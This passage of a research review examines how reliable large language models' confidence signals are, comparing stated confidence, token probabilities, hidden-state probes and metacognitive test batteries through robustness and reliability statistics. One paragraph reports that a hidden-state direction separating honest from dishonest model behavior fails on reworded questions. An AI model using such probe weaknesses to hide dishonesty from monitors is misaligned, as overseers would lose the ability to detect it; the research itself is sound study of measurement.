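A cautious person might still pass, because losing a point can feel worse than gaining one feels good, but at 90% confidence this would make sense only if each point lost mattered more than 4.5 times as much as each point gained. It is also uncertain whether such small models choose by comparing payoffs or maximising points at all. If they don't, their choice is a weak test of their confidence.

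Passing was often sensible given the models' accuracy, and their high confidence numbers look more misplaced than their passes. On the 842 test questions where Ghosh and colleagues had all the measures they wanted to compare, the models were right 28% of the time. At that accuracy, answering every question would lose about 1.2 points per question on average.

The high numbers also limited how well the two formats could agree. Even if the models had passed on all 1,879 questions where they wrote less than 90, about 3,500 of their passes would have been on other questions, so the correlation between writing at least 90 and choosing to answer would have been only 0.50. Differences between numbers such as 90 and 100 might have raised the full correlation somewhat, but 0.60 was hard to reach with numbers this high. This limit can't explain a correlation of −0.069, which means that higher numbers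 went with slightly more passing.

That negative value may partly reflect differences between models, because Ghosh and colleagues give one correlation per pair of formats instead of one per model. If one model always wrote 100 and passed often, while another wrote 90 and rarely passed, the pooled correlation could be negative even if each model was consistent with itself. One of the five models was also a base model, not trained to follow instructions, and it used essentially only the labels "certain" and "no idea".

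The study also contradicts Meyer and colleagues about sampled answers. Ghosh and colleagues took ten samples per question and compared agreement among the samples with the confidence labels, after adjusting both to match observed accuracy. Agreement had about twice the resolution of the labels, so it separated questions with high and low accuracy much better. The results may differ because of the number of samples or because of the models, since the stated confidence of DeepSeek and Claude was far more informative.

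Different formats can also give the same number different meanings. One prompt in *Reported Confidence in LLMs Tracks Commitment More Than Correctness* (2026) defines 70 as "moderately confident". The list of phrases in *Causal Evidence that Language Models use Confidence to Drive Behavior* puts 0.7 on the border between "Likely" and "Very good chance". A model that followed both prompts carefully could give different scores to the same answer.

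### How many scores are at the top?

Very high scores are common in larger models too, although studies count them differently.

| Models | Share of replies | Score |
|---|---|---|
| Five Qwen2.5 models (Ghosh and colleagues) | 87.5% | 90 or more |
| Seven open models with 3 to 9 billion parameters (Cacioli) | 91.7% | 95 or more |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro (Dai and Wang) | 68.4% | exactly 100 |
| GPT-5.2 (Dai and Wang) | 42.1% | exactly 95 |
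| LLaMA-4-Maverick (Dai and Wang) | 35.6% | exactly 90 |

The second row comes from *Verbal Confidence Saturation in 3–9B Open-Weight Instruction-Tuned LLMs* (Cacioli, 2026), which tested seven models on 524 trivia questions and asked for a confidence percentage after each answer. Depending on the model, 72.4% to 96.8% of the scores were 95 or above. Two models never gave a score below 50, although all seven got nearly a quarter or more of the questions wrong.

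A program can't do much with a signal that is the same for more than 90% of its inputs. But the remaining scores weren't random, and AUROC ranged from 0.527 to 0.683, slightly to moderately better than guessing. The average confidence of all seven models on each question had a rank correlation of 0.50 with the question's difficulty. Cacioli concludes that the models hold information about which questions are hard, and that most of it is lost when they state their confidence as a number.

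Cacioli also split the questions randomly into halves and checked whether both halves led to the same verdict on a model's confidence. They did for all 14 combinations of model and answer format. This resembles a split-half reliability test, but it splits the questions instead of the prompt wordings. It shows that the same models would probably fail again on other trivia questions, but not how their scores would change with another wording.

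Dai and Wang found that models use only a small part of the scale even when they don't always give the maximum. Each of the six models used between 15 and 28 of the 101 possible numbers, and its three most common numbers made up 78.2% to 92.1% of its replies. These were round numbers, and they remained common under random sampling. At a temperature of 1, 88.1% of GPT-5.2's scores on general-knowledge questions were still multiples of five.

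These figures are slightly uncertain because the paper reports an overall share of 85.3% for GPT-5.2's top three numbers, but the shares for the three sets of questions average about 84%. The difference is too small to affect the conclusion.

Like a coarse answer scale, this habit can hide some instability and exaggerate the rest, because a model that nearly always writes 90, 95 or 100 can only change its score by 5 points or more. The number a model writes most often is also a poor indicator of its accuracy. Gemini 3.1 Pro was right on only 79% of the questions for which it wrote 100, and GPT-5.2 was right on 85% of those for which it wrote 95.

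### Replies without a readable score

Karmakar and Chatterjee also counted how often they could extract a number from a model's reply at all. They varied the prompt that obtained the answer and then sent the same request for confidence. With one wording of the answer prompt, Mistral-7B's replies were mostly unusable:

| Question set | Readable scores, decimal request | Readable scores, percentage request |
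|---|---|---|
| SST-2 (film reviews) | 0.2% | 32.4% |
| MNLI (inference) | 4.6% | 13.4% |
| AG News (news topics) | 0.6% | 10.0% |
| ARC-Challenge (science) | 20.6% | 77.6% |
| MMLU-Pro (mixed subjects) | 42.4% | 64.2% |

The decimal request produced usable scores for one of the 500 film review questions and three of the 500 news topic questions. Three other wordings of the answer prompt produced readable scores for 94% to 99% of the film reviews. The model could state its confidence in the required form, but one earlier prompt stopped it from doing so.

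The experimenters allowed only eight tokens for the confidence reply, which may have contributed to the missing scores. A model that began with "I am confident that my answer is" could have reached the limit before giving the number. Karmakar and Chatterjee recommend reporting the rate of readable scores separately for every combination of model, question set and prompt. In their data, an overall average of 60% to 70% for Mistral would have hidden the near-total failures.

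Cacioli found that scores were missing more often for correct answers (18.8%) than for incorrect ones (10.1%). Leaving those questions out therefore makes the remaining set harder than the original.

Cacioli's attempt to replace the percentage with ten verbal labels failed in another way. Five of the seven models had accuracy below 5% with the labels, compared with 59% to 76% when models stated a percentage. For the other two, only 30.7% and 13.5% of the replies were readable.

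Cacioli suggests that the ten labels, their wording or an instruction not to reason could be responsible. A simpler explanation is the position of the prompt. It told the models to judge how likely "the answer above" was to be correct before they had answered anything, and it never told them to answer the question. *Causal Evidence that Language Models use Confidence to Drive Behavior* uses almost the same labels in a second prompt that shows the model its earlier answer. Cacioli's result is therefore weak evidence against labels in general, but a good reason to check accuracy whenever the confidence request changes.

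### What alpha would these results imply?

None of these studies reports Cronbach's alpha across reworded requests for confidence, and there may be no published value. *An LLM-Native Psychometric Instrument Reveals a Self-Report--Behavior Gap Across 25 Models* (2026) reports high alphas for another kind of self-report, from 0.930 to 0.974 on questionnaire scales such as boldness and deference. But its data has models as rows and different questionnaire items as columns, so those values don't show whether one model's confidence varies consistently from question to question.

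We can still calculate alpha if we assume that the scores in every column have the same standard deviation. Alpha is then the Spearman-Brown formula applied to the average correlation between columns. For Kale's two instructions, a correlation of 0.84 gives an alpha of 1.68/1.84, or 0.91, and a correlation of 0.88 gives 0.94. For the three formats used by Ghosh and colleagues, the average correlation is (0.126 − 0.069 + 0.247)/3, or 0.101, so alpha is 0.304/1.203, or 0.25. We calculated all the alphas in this table from published correlations; the researchers did not report them.

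| Scores combined | Average correlation | Implied alpha |
|---|---|---|
| Two instructions, GPT-5 with web search | 0.84 | 0.91 |
| Two instructions, Claude Sonnet 4.6 without web search | 0.88 | 0.94 |
| Number, label and choice, Qwen2.5 | 0.10 | 0.25 |
| Label and choice, Qwen2.5 | 0.25 | 0.40 |
| Number and label, Qwen2.5 | 0.13 | 0.22 |
| Number and choice, Qwen2.5 | −0.07 | −0.15 |

The average correlation is also the implied reliability of a single score, so its column allows a fairer comparison between two instructions and three formats. Adding a measurement usually raises reliability, but alpha is higher for the label and the choice alone than for all three formats, because the number correlates so weakly with the other two.

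Sampling error alone makes the two high values uncertain. The ends of the confidence intervals for Kale's correlations correspond to alphas of about 0.87 and 0.96. If the standard deviations differed between the two instructions, alpha would also be somewhat lower than the formula gives.

The value of 0.25 needs more caution. It comes from rank correlations, so it describes an average of ranks, not of the original scores. The formats also aren't parallel forms. A model's choice to pass may depend on its loss aversion as well as its confidence, and a two-way choice can't distinguish 70% from 99% confidence. Unequal loadings make alpha too low, so the three formats together might measure something more reliably than 0.25 suggests. Ghosh and colleagues also don't say whether all three formats referred to the same answer.

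*From Prompts to Constructs*, a 2025 guide to using language models in psychology, describes reliabilities of 0.70 to 0.90 as common benchmarks for questionnaires completed by people. Repeating a well-known personality inventory after eight weeks gives a reliability of 0.76 to 0.84. Kale's correlations would look good by those standards, but people answering the inventory had two months to change, while the models received two nearly identical instructions.

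According to the guide, a score's correlation with anything else also can't exceed the square root of its reliability. The limit is 0.92 for a reliability of 0.85 and 0.32 for a reliability of 0.10. If the three Qwen2.5 formats shared only a common confidence and the rest of their variation was random error, no single format could correlate with correctness by more than 0.32. But the rest may not be random, because something that affects only the labels might still be related to whether the answer is right.

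### Is the gap due to model size, format or the ceiling?

Kale's comparison and the one by Ghosh and colleagues differ in at least three ways: the models, how much the request was changed, and the share of scores near the maximum. No published study varies these three factors separately.

Some evidence suggests that larger models state confidence more consistently. When Xia and colleagues asked for confidence in different ways, the scores from larger models correlated more closely. That fits with high correlations for GPT-5 and Claude and low ones for models with at most 7 billion parameters. Karmakar and Chatterjee found no such pattern among ten models with 1 to 7.6 billion parameters. The rank correlation between size and sensitivity to the prompt was between −0.24 and 0.47. But they measured changes in accuracy, not confidence, and even their largest models were small.

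Ghosh and colleagues could help answer the question by publishing a correlation for each of their five models. If agreement between formats rose steadily from the smallest model to the largest, size would be a more convincing explanation.

The ceiling alone could explain much of the gap. If the errors stayed the same size, a reliability of 0.85 at a standard deviation of 20 points would fall to 0.10 at a standard deviation of about 8 points. Almost nine in ten of the Qwen2.5 scores were 90 or above, so they may well have varied that little, although neither paper reports the spread of its scores.

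But the ceiling on the numbers can't explain why the labels and the choices also agreed poorly, because their correlation of 0.247 doesn't involve the numbers. Some other difference between the formats must be responsible, unless the labels were also nearly all the same. Gemini 3.1 Pro, a large model, wrote 100 for more than two-thirds of its answers, so being large doesn't guarantee enough variation for a high coefficient.

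The change of format is therefore the most plausible explanation for at least part of the gap. But how much the scores change doesn't depend only on how different two requests look. For DeepSeek, reversing the question changed the scores about half as much as a paraphrase did. The paraphrase also changed the scale, which may have mattered more than turning "correct" into "incorrect".

A slightly reworded request might work well even in the small models. *Wired for Overconfidence* (2026) traces inflated confidence to particular internal components of Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct, one of the five models that Ghosh and colleagues used. The paper repeats the analysis with three new requests, including "How certain are you that it is correct?" and "How likely is it that your answer is accurate?" Three or four of the five most important components, and six to eight of the top ten, were the same as for the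 original request.

This overlap suggests that the model produces its number in a similar way under different wordings, which should make the scores correlate. The scores may still be inaccurate, because the shared components are the ones that inflate confidence, and an error that every wording shares doesn't lower alpha. A study of small rewordings in Qwen2.5-3B could therefore find a high alpha and badly inflated scores, even though the model's numbers, labels and choices disagree.

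## How stable is confidence read from token probabilities and hidden states?

On the measure used by Xia and colleagues, the confidence numbers a model writes when asked depended less on prompt wording than scores calculated from token probabilities or hidden states did, which is the opposite of what we might expect. A value of 1 means that rewording the instruction to answer never changed the score. Stated confidence got 0.98 to 0.99, P(True) got 0.93 to 0.95, and a probe called SAPLMA got 0.86 to 0.92.

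But this measure is a paraphrase-consistency score, which depends only on how much each question's scores change between wordings. A reliability coefficient also depends on how much scores differ between questions, so it could rank the same methods differently.

### Ten methods and ten instructions

The figures come from the revised version of a paper that Xia and colleagues released in January 2026. They tested 11 models on 1,000 questions each from Natural Questions, SciQ, TriviaQA and PopQA. Each model used greedy decoding to answer every question under ten instructions.

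Ten methods then scored the answers. They include token probability, P(True), stated confidence and the two probes from the titanium example. SAPLMA reads the hidden state at the end of the answer, and P(IK), short for "I know", reads the one at the end of the question. The other five are less common:

- Boosted probability adjusts the token probabilities by identifying dominant tokens.
- Platt scaling puts the token-probability score through an S-shaped curve, with two parameters fitted to training questions.
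- The attention score and the hidden score each reduce one layer of the model to a single number, which a fitted formula turns into a probability.
- Calib1 is a separate classifier that reads only the text of the question and the answer.

For each question, Xia and colleagues took the standard deviation of a method's scores across the instructions. They then defined

robustness = 1 − average standard deviation within a question.

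On the titanium question, Mistral-123B's stated confidence was 1.00 half the time and 0.00 the other half, giving a standard deviation of 0.5 and a robustness of 0.50. This is the lowest robustness possible for scores between 0 and 1, so the measure runs from 0.5 to 1, and values above 0.9 are less impressive than they look. On the same question, robustness was 0.62 for SAPLMA and 0.72 for P(True).

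The table gives the lowest and highest results among the four question sets, averaged over models. The middle column shows robustness converted to a standard deviation on a scale from 0 to 100.

| Method | Robustness | Spread in points | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|
| Token probability | 0.94 to 0.95 | 5 to 6 | 0.68 to 0.84 |
| Boosted probability | 0.98 to 0.99 | 1 to 2 | 0.71 to 0.86 |
| Platt scaling | 0.99 | 1 | 0.68 to 0.84 |
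| P(True) | 0.93 to 0.95 | 5 to 7 | 0.70 to 0.80 |
| Attention score | 0.99 | 1 | 0.55 to 0.61 |
| Hidden score | 0.98 to 0.99 | 1 to 2 | 0.52 to 0.61 |
| SAPLMA | 0.86 to 0.92 | 8 to 14 | 0.67 to 0.88 |
| P(IK) | 0.96 to 0.98 | 2 to 4 | 0.64 to 0.82 |
| Stated confidence | 0.98 to 0.99 | 1 to 2 | 0.60 to 0.66 |
| Calib1 | 0.98 to 0.99 | 1 to 2 | 0.60 to 0.78 |

SAPLMA's scores changed the most, but they separated right from wrong answers better than any other method's on three of the four question sets. The attention and hidden scores hardly changed and were only slightly better than guessing. Across all combinations of model and method, the rank correlation between robustness and AUROC was −0.33.

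The average spread can also be small when confidence changes a lot on a few questions. On TriviaQA, the average spread for stated confidence was 1.5 points. That could mean that confidence moved by about 1.5 points on every question, or that it flipped completely on 3% of questions, as it did on the titanium question, and never moved on the rest.

The ranking of the methods also varied by model. With GPT-4o, P(True) had a robustness of 0.976 and stated confidence had 0.962. Xia and colleagues could apply only five of the methods to GPT-4o, because the only internal information available was the scores of the 20 most probable tokens at each step.

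### Why a robust score need not be reliable

Robustness is roughly one minus the standard error of a single score, with constant shifts between wordings counted as error. In the made-up table of wordings A, B and C, robustness therefore stays at 0.92 whether the questions' averages are 10, 4 or 2 points apart, while alpha falls from 0.96 to 0.73 to −0.07. If a model writes 95% after every answer, its robustness is a perfect 1, but its reliability coefficient is undefined.

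The ranking could therefore reverse. Stated confidence had an average spread of about 1.4 points within a question, and SAPLMA had one of about 11.5. Suppose that stated confidence bunches near the top of the scale, with an overall standard deviation of 3 points, and that SAPLMA's scores have one of 35 points. If the error is the same size on every question, the reliabilities of a single score are roughly

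stated confidence: 1 − 1.4²/3² = 0.78

SAPLMA: 1 − 11.5²/35² = 0.89.

The overall standard deviations are invented, because Xia and colleagues don't report them. Without them, nobody can tell which method is more reliable.

Platt scaling shows the problem with real data. Its curve always rises, so it ranks answers in the same order as token probability, and the two methods have the same AUROC on all four question sets. But the curve also compresses the scores. On the titanium question, it turned token probabilities of 0.79 to 1.00 into scores of 0.68 to 0.73. Robustness rose from about 0.95 to 0.99, although the scores contained no new information. A straight line would shrink the errors and the real differences between questions by the same factor, leaving every reliability coefficient unchanged.

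The choice of which scores to count also favors high robustness. Xia and colleagues left out the score for a reworded instruction if it led to an answer with a different meaning from the answer under the default instruction. On average, they kept 64% of the wordings on PopQA, 70% on Natural Questions, 86% on SciQ and 88% on TriviaQA. These shares include the default instruction, which is always kept, so on PopQA they kept only about 60% of the other nine.

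This rule is reasonable, since a different answer may deserve a different confidence. But a model probably changes its answer most often when it is unsure, and its confidence may be least steady on those questions. The formula makes this worse. If all nine other instructions change the answer, one score remains, its standard deviation is zero, and the question counts as perfectly robust. If two scores remain, the variance will on average be half what it should be, because the formula divides by the number of scores instead of one less than that number.

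The remaining answers can still differ in wording (for example, "Concave" and "Concave lens"), so part of the spread in token probability comes from these differences.

### Rewording the request for confidence

The ten instructions tell the model how to answer, and the later request for confidence stays the same. This is an easy test for stated confidence because, if the answer doesn't change, the model's input is nearly the same each time it states its confidence.

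Xia and colleagues therefore ran a second test with seven requests for confidence. Average robustness fell from 0.986 to 0.913, which means the typical spread rose from 1.4 to 8.7 points on a scale from 0 to 100. The spread was largest on PopQA, at 10.5 points, and smallest on SciQ, at 7.2.

Five of the requests were for a number and two were for a phrase such as "Highly Likely". Converting the phrases into numbers adds to the spread. "Almost Certain" becomes 0.95, so a model that chose the highest option under all seven requests would still have a standard deviation of 2.3 points. The request for "certainty" may also have added some error, because the paper gives its scale as 0 to 1 but the printed prompt specifies a number between 0 and 10.

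The paper also maps how each model's scores correlate across different requests, and these correlations are closer to reliability coefficients. Scores were more closely correlated when the request changed the scale or a word such as "probability" than when it asked for a phrase. Models with up to 32 billion parameters had the most trouble with a multiple-choice list of phrases. This fits the weak agreement between numbers and labels in *Measurement Validity and Representation Dynamics of Confidence Signals in Large Language Models*, which used even smaller models.

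A robustness of 0.913 would put stated confidence below P(True), but that comparison isn't fair either, because Xia and colleagues never reworded the true-or-false question that P(True) depends on. Asking whether an answer is "correct" instead of "true" might change P(True) too.

Robustness also depends on the number of wordings. With two scores, the standard deviation is half the difference between them. Meyer and colleagues found an average change of 0.084 when they paraphrased their request to DeepSeek Flash, which corresponds to a robustness of 0.958. If the errors were normally distributed, seven wordings with errors of the same size would give a robustness of about 0.93. The number of wordings would then explain much of the apparent gap between DeepSeek and the older models.

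### Does the score change when the answer does?

A confidence score that doesn't depend on the answer can be perfectly robust, so Xia and colleagues added two measures. They kept the instruction fixed, sampled ten answers to each question at a temperature of 0.7, and had GPT-4o group the answers by meaning. In a sample of the groupings, one human annotator approved 97.5% and another approved 96.5%.

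Stability is one minus the average standard deviation of the scores within the largest group. It should be high, because those answers all mean the same thing. Sensitivity compares the largest group with the smallest. If *D*(*A*, *B*) is the average absolute gap between a score from group *A* and a score from group *B*, then

sensitivity = average of |*D*(largest, smallest) − *D*(largest, largest)|.

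The simulation that motivates these measures used 100,000 questions of random difficulty, with ten answers each, and four rules for assigning confidence:

| Rule | Calibration error | AUROC | Stability | Sensitivity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 if the answer is right, 0 if it is wrong | 0.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| The chance of a right answer, given the difficulty | 0.01 | 0.83 | 1.00 | 0.00 |
| 1 or 0 at random, with that same chance of a 1 | 0.33 | 0.67 | 0.72 | 0.18 |
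| Always 0.5 | 0.00 | 0.50 | 1.00 | 0.00 |

The random rule ignores the answer but still has a sensitivity of 0.18, because the formula takes an absolute value for each question and accidental gaps add up instead of cancelling. Sensitivity is therefore of little use unless stability is reported with it.

Most of the real methods were stable and insensitive. P(True) had the highest sensitivity, at 0.228, followed by token probability at 0.182 and SAPLMA at 0.180. These three also had the lowest stability, between 0.89 and 0.97. Stated confidence had a stability of 0.98 to 1.00 but a sensitivity of only 0.057. P(IK), which doesn't take the answer as input, had a sensitivity of exactly zero, but it came first when Xia and colleagues averaged each method's ranking over all their measures, which is a reason to distrust such averages.

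A method can have high sensitivity and still give the worse answer the higher score. On the question of which lens is thicker at the edges, Llama-70B stated a confidence of 1.00 in the wrong answer, "Convex", and 0.00 in both "Concave lens" and "Concave". Its stability and sensitivity on this question are both a perfect 1.00. SAPLMA failed differently, giving the equivalent answers "Concave lens" and "Concave" scores of 0.07 and 1.00. Xia and colleagues suggest that it reacts to small changes at the end of an answer because it reads only the last token.

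They also checked whether sensitivity was higher when one of the two answers was right and the other wrong. It rose from 0.231 to 0.347 for P(True) and from 0.170 to 0.270 for SAPLMA, but only from 0.084 to 0.089 for stated confidence. The confidence a model stated therefore changed about as much between two wrong answers, or two right ones, as between a right answer and a wrong one.

### Rewording and translating the fact itself

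Xia and colleagues kept every question as it was, but Mahaut, Aina and colleagues had earlier tried the harder test of rewording the fact in *Factual Confidence of LLMs* (2024). They tested eight open models from the Falcon and Mistral families on simple statements from Wikipedia data, such as "Victor Hugo was born in France". They made false statements by swapping in a wrong detail, such as China. One of the eight models, Mixtral Instruct, wrote ten paraphrases of each statement, and about eight per statement remained after the researchers removed repeats and paraphrases that changed the meaning.

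Their main method was a probe of the same type as SAPLMA, trained on about 54,000 statements. They made ten sets, each with one randomly chosen paraphrase of every statement, and measured how well the scores separated true statements from false ones in each set. The results hardly varied across sets. The largest standard deviation they mention, from a similar test with questions, was about 3 percentage points.

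The scores for individual facts were much less steady. Many facts got almost the same score under every paraphrase, but many others had standard deviations of up to 0.5, and a few reached 0.7. If the scores run from 0 to 1, a standard deviation of 0.7 is possible only when two wordings remain, one scored 0 and the other 1.

These findings are compatible. Suppose one true statement gets 0.9 under its first wording and 0.4 under its second, while another gets 0.4 and 0.9. Each set of wordings contains one high score and one low score, so overall performance is the same. But someone who relies on the score for a single statement would get a different result depending on its wording.

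Mahaut and colleagues also translated the statements into French and Polish and calculated rank correlations between the translations' scores and the English scores. These correlations are the closest either study comes to a parallel-forms reliability coefficient for a hidden-state score.

| Model | English and French | English and Polish |
|---|---|---|
| Falcon 40B | 0.90 | 0.86 |
| Falcon 40B Instruct | 0.92 | 0.87 |
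| Mixtral 46.7B | 0.87 | 0.77 |
| Falcon 7B | 0.79 | 0.44 |
| Falcon 7B Instruct | 0.67 | 0.35 |
| Mistral 7B | 0.67 | 0.58 |
| Mistral 7B Instruct | 0.65 | 0.53 |

The large models did well, especially given that the probe was trained only on English. But half the test statements were true and half false, which makes the spread of scores unusually wide. If a probe ranked every true statement above every false one in both languages but ordered the statements randomly within each half, the rank correlation would still be 0.75. Assuming the published correlations cover both halves, they are weaker evidence of whether the probe ranks two true statements consistently.

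The low figures for Polish may also reflect the models' command of Polish more than the stability of their confidence. Rank correlations ignore constant shifts in confidence between languages. Mahaut and colleagues found statistically significant differences between the languages for all models, but with thousands of statements, even a tiny shift would be significant.

Later work suggests that probes are less robust to rewording. *LLM Knowledge is Brittle* (2025) tested the same type of probe, a simpler linear probe, and a method based on the model's output on statements that had been changed to look less like the model's training data while keeping their meaning. It concluded that representations of truthfulness "rely on superficial resemblance".

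*Linear Separability of Activation Representations after Supervised Fine-Tuning on Incorrect Responses* (2026) reports the largest drop. In five models, a direction in the hidden states separated honest from dishonest behavior almost perfectly, with an AUROC of at least 0.9997. On 106 reworded questions, the AUROC fell to between 0.52 and 0.59, and replacing some words with synonyms was enough to cause the drop. This direction isn't a confidence score, but the result shows that a probe can learn the phrasing of its training questions instead of what they have in common. Mahaut and colleagues' probe may have avoided this problem because it learned from many more statements.

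### What rewording changes inside the model

Hidden states can also help explain why stated confidence moves when the request changes. *Wired for Overconfidence* reports that, for Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct, six to eight of the top ten components overlap across reworded requests, far more than expected by chance. When the researchers kept the request and switched to other question sets, eight of the ten components from the original set reappeared in both of the others. Changing a few words of the request therefore altered the list at least as much as moving from open factual questions to a multiple-choice exam.

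The size of the effect changed more than the list did. The researchers measured how strongly the model preferred high numbers over low ones just before it wrote its confidence. They then replaced the model's wrong answer with the correct one, using cases where this lowered the preference. The preference fell by an average of 10.63 units when the prompt asked "How certain are you that it is correct?" and 3.35 units when it asked "How likely is it that your answer is accurate?"

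The original request gave a drop of 7.07 in this comparison and 8.50 in another part of the paper, so small differences between requests may not mean much, though a threefold difference is harder to dismiss. In a separate check, a plausible wrong answer lowered the preference by 7.71 units, nearly as much as the correct answer did. The model's confidence in these cases seems to have depended on whether the answer was its own rather than on whether it was right.

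Other studies suggest that stated confidence and the scores researchers extract from a model can change independently. *How do LLMs Compute Verbal Confidence* (2026) found that the hidden state just after an answer explained 38% of the variance in stated confidence beyond what token probabilities explained. *Not One Belief* (2026) cites work by Miao and Ungar in which the direction that predicts accuracy was almost at right angles to the direction behind stated confidence. A change along one would then barely affect the other, so a steady probe score wouldn't show that stated confidence is steady too.

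### Agreement between answers

Many studies of paraphrasing measure only whether the model gives the same answer, not how confident it is. Jin, Kleiman-Weiner and colleagues (2024), in *Language Model Alignment in Multilingual Trolley Problems*, asked models which of two groups a self-driving car with failed brakes should save. They tested two Llama 3 models with five paraphrases in 14 languages. In 75.9% of cases, at least four of the five paraphrases produced the same choice. If the models had chosen by tossing a coin, this would have happened in 37.5% of cases.

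Any two paraphrases agreed 81% of the time, and Fleiss' kappa was 0.56. The formula for kappa is

kappa = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement).

Together, the two figures imply a chance agreement of about 0.57, slightly more than the 0.50 for two equally popular options.

Raw agreement corresponds to robustness because it measures only changes between wordings. Kappa is more like a reliability coefficient because it also depends on how much the answers vary across questions. If a model chooses each of two options half the time and two wordings agree on 95% of questions, kappa is 0.90. If it chooses one option 95% of the time, the same agreement gives a kappa of only 0.47. If it always chooses the same option, agreement is perfect but kappa is undefined.

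Neither measure can show how stable confidence is. All ten instructions produced the answer titanium, so agreement was 100%, but stated confidence had the lowest possible robustness. Conversely, if the probability of "yes" is 0.52 under one wording and 0.48 under another, the most probable answer changes but the confidence score moves by only 0.04.

*Hallucination-R1* (2026) uses a stricter measure, the share of originally correct answers that become wrong under at least one of five paraphrases. Larger models usually made fewer errors on a single paraphrase, but many of their correct answers still failed this test. The measure rises with the number of paraphrases even if the model's stability doesn't change. If each paraphrase independently had a 5% chance of producing a wrong answer, 23% of correct answers would fail with five paraphrases and 40% with ten.

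## Can confidence tests reliably tell one model from another?

In the tables so far, each row has been a question and each column a wording. In studies that compare models, each row is usually a model and each column a set of tasks, and each cell contains a summary such as the AUROC of the model's confidence scores on those tasks. Alpha then indicates how well the total score ranks the models. It is high if the models that do well on one set of tasks also do well on the others.

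High reliability for models' average confidence doesn't show whether a model would repeat its score on any single question. Suppose several models state their confidence on 100 questions, and each score has a random error of 15 points. Averaging a model's scores reduces the error to 1.5 points. If the models' true averages have a standard deviation of 10 points, the reliability of the averages is 100/(100 + 2.25), or 0.98, but a single score is still typically off by 15 points.

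### The Metacognitive Monitoring Battery

Cacioli (2026), in *The Metacognitive Monitoring Battery*, gave 20 models 524 questions in six groups called tracks: learning, metacognition, social cognition, attention, executive function and prospective regulation (deciding in advance whether to ask for help). One question asks which is larger, 0.000999 or 0.00100. After each answer, the model chose whether to keep or withdraw it and whether to bet that it was correct. The main measure is the withdraw delta:

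P(withdraw | wrong answer) − P(withdraw | right answer)

A model that withdraws 60% of its wrong answers and 10% of its right ones has a withdraw delta of 50 points. A model that keeps or withdraws all of its answers scores zero.

Alpha across the six tracks was 0.54, presumably for the withdraw delta. Cacioli also correlated the learning, metacognition and attention tracks with the other three and got 0.51, which the Spearman-Brown formula raises to 0.68. But six tracks can be split into two groups of three in ten ways, and alpha is roughly the average of the corrected correlations from all ten. The other nine must therefore average about 0.52, so this split was unusually favorable.

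Cacioli argues that theory predicts a moderate alpha. People who are good at judging their own answers in one domain are not always good at it in another, so tracks from six domains shouldn't agree closely.

### Specialized models or a noisy test?

In this table, a model's special strength in one domain counts as error, like random noise. An alpha of 0.54 for six columns corresponds to an average correlation of 0.16 between tracks. Either six precise measures of nearly unrelated abilities or six poor measures of a single ability would produce that alpha.

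We can tell them apart by measuring how reliable each track is by itself. Dividing the correlation between two tracks by the square root of the product of their reliabilities estimates how strongly the underlying abilities correlate.

| Reliability of each track | Implied correlation between abilities |
|---|---|
| 0.90 | 0.18 |
| 0.50 | 0.33 |
| 0.30 | 0.55 |
| 0.16 | 1.00 |

Cacioli's defence holds only if the value is near the top of the table, but the small number of wrong answers suggests it is lower. *Screen Before You Interpret* (Cacioli, 2026), a corrected analysis of the same data, lists how many errors each model made across five of the six tracks. The median is 36, or about seven per track. If a model would withdraw 30% of its wrong answers in the long run, the percentage it withdraws in a sample of seven has a standard error of 17 percentage points.

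The most extreme case of specialization is Claude Sonnet 4.6, whose withdraw delta was 8 points on learning and 93 on executive function. But it got 97.7% of the 88 executive function questions right, so it made only two errors. It must have withdrawn both wrong answers, along with 7% of its right ones. If it had kept one of the two wrong answers, its withdraw delta would have been 43. Claude Opus 4.6 made no errors on that track, so it has no withdraw delta there.

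*The Metacognitive Profile Atlas* (Cacioli, 2026), a larger study, tested specialization more directly, using stated confidence. In it, 33 models answered up to 1,500 questions from six subject groups in MMLU, a multiple-choice exam, and gave their confidence from 0 to 100. Cacioli randomly split the questions into halves and calculated each model's AUROC for every subject group in both halves. If a model's confidence is more informative in some subjects than in others, the same subjects should stand out in both halves. The median correlation between a model's two AUROC profiles was only 0.157, or 0.27 after the Spearman-Brown correction.

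Most of what looked like a model's individual profile was therefore noise, even with 250 questions per subject group. The battery's tracks have only 60 to 116 questions each. Models may still specialize on them, because the tracks differ from one another more than exam subjects do, but the battery's alpha isn't evidence of that specialization.

### Recording errors can raise a coefficient

Cacioli (2026), in *Before You Interpret the Profile*, used the battery's data to develop validity scales for language models. In personality tests, these scales detect people whose answers follow a fixed pattern, such as denying every fault. Two of the new scales are L, the share of wrong answers that a model keeps, and K, the share of wrong answers that it bets on. Across the six tracks, alpha was 0.921 for L and 0.953 for K.

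Cacioli later replaced these values with 0.64 for L and 0.88 for K, based on the 17 models with complete tracks. DeepSeek-R1 had declined 71 of the 72 free-text questions, but the software had recorded each refusal as a wrong answer that the model kept and bet on. An automatic comparison with the answer key had also marked correct answers wrong, such as "ln|x| + C" where the key had "ln(x)". Of the 168 errors it recorded in that track, 83 were correct answers.

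The main corrected analysis drops the free-text track. Removing one of six equally good columns would only lower an alpha from 0.921 to 0.91, so most of the fall in alpha must have other causes. The battery's alpha of 0.54 includes the same faulty track, so it needs recalculating too.

The original validity-scale paper also reports split-half reliabilities of 0.955 to 0.989 within tracks. The defence of the battery depends on high reliability within tracks, but these figures come from the uncorrected data and describe the validity scales, not the withdraw delta. A model's general tendency to keep its answers can be very consistent even if its ability to pick out wrong answers isn't. The withdraw delta subtracts this tendency, so it can be much less reliable, like the reaction-time differences in the flanker task.

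Like other shared errors, false values can raise reliability. In the first version of the atlas, Cacioli's software recorded a confidence of 50 for 980 GPT-oss-120B replies that had no readable score. Removing these values raised the model's AUROC from 0.530 to 0.800 and moved it from near the bottom of the 33 models to second place. The correlation between test halves, with models as rows, was slightly higher in the faulty version (0.893) than in the corrected one (0.868), because the same mistake had affected both halves.

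### Rankings repeat only under similar conditions

A correlation of 0.868 between halves is still high, and the Spearman-Brown formula raises it to 0.93 for the full set of questions. Twenty of the models also answered a separate sample of 500 MMLU questions, only 71 of which were also in the atlas. Cacioli found that AUROC correlated at 0.88 between the two samples. A single exam with a single confidence prompt can therefore rank a varied group of models well.

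Similar models are harder to rank. AUROC has a standard deviation of 0.090 across all 33 models but only 0.031 across the eight Claude models. If the errors are the same size in both groups, the formula for range restriction gives a reliability of 0.40 for the Claude models, compared with 0.93 for all 33. Most of the spread among the Claude models comes from Opus 4.1, the weakest of the eight. Without it, the differences between them are smaller than would be expected from noise alone.

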